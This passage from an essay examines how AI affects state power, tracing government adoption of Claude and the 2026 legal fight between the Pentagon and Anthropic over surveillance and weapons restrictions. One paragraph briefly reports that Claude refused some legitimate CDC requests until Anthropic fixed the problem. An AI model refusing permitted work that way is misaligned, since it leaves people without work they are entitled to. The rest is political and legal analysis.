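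Since then, governments have adopted AI more widely, but adoption does not show that controlling people has become cheaper. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how quickly Claude, Anthropic's AI model, spread through the American government. The Pentagon began using a special version in March 2025, and that August Anthropic announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches of government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei knows the technology well, but he was warning about what AI could do and did not measure what surveillance costs.

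Rulers also have to deal with disobedience. Officials can leak or delay, and soldiers can refuse to fire. AI models sometimes refuse too. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A government has to persuade or replace reluctant officials one at a time, but a change to a model alters every copy. This difference may matter more to a would-be despot than saving on salaries.

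In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a reason to expect all this to happen slowly. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what AI can do. A police force with excellent AI would still have to combine its records, retrain its staff and change its procedures before it could watch everyone. Government can be slow even when it wants a technology. The Pentagon, for example, took 18 months to vet Anthropic for a top-secret clearance.

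Their objection applies less to refusing access, since a cloud company can close an account immediately. But losing the account does little harm until the customer has reorganized its work around AI. Slow change gives courts and legislatures time to act, though they may not.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Wittfogel's hydraulic ruler controlled both the waterworks and the army. In the United States, private companies own most of the compute, while the state has the power to coerce. Carvalho expects the two to merge, but in 2026 they came into open conflict.

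Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The company had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. In fall 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

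On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to comply. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for vendors that might expose the military to spying or sabotage, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The district court later remarked that these threats were contradictory, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

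Anthropic still refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Amazon and Google, which rent Anthropic most of its compute, are defense contractors, so the ban, taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from the hardware it runs on. The government could make this threat without owning the data centers because it had power over the companies that did.

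Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts, under two laws. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in Anthropic's favor on most claims. The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the ban on contractors went beyond what the law allowed. By then, the government had backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after the Pentagon installed it.

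On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation under the other law. The majority held that Hegseth had stayed within his authority because weighing the risks of new technology was his responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The courts drew different conclusions from the fact that nobody fully understands how AI models work. At the hearing in May, one of the two judges who later formed the majority called Claude "a fundamental black box", and both suggested that this unpredictability could justify the Pentagon's caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The California judge noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other such black box.

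The rulings concern different laws, so neither cancels the other. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not announced a decision by late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

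Many independent groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic, including employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, technology trade associations, retired military officers and 149 former judges. In Wittfogel's account, a hydraulic despot would not have faced such organized opposition. But courts can also defer to the government they are supposed to restrain. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case, giving more weight to the military's need to secure AI during an active conflict than to the financial harm to one company.

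The Pentagon's supporters worry more about the company's power than the state's. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Anthropic is free to criticize the government or decline its business, but that a vendor of critical technology should not keep control over lawful military uses. This would be a serious concern if one company controlled all advanced AI, since that company could overrule an elected government by refusing to serve it. Anthropic was far from having that control, and Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors.

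Competition among AI companies kept the government from depending on Anthropic and made the company easier to punish. The government was still reluctant to give up Anthropic's best models. By August, while defending the designation in court, it was discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos, in sensitive work.
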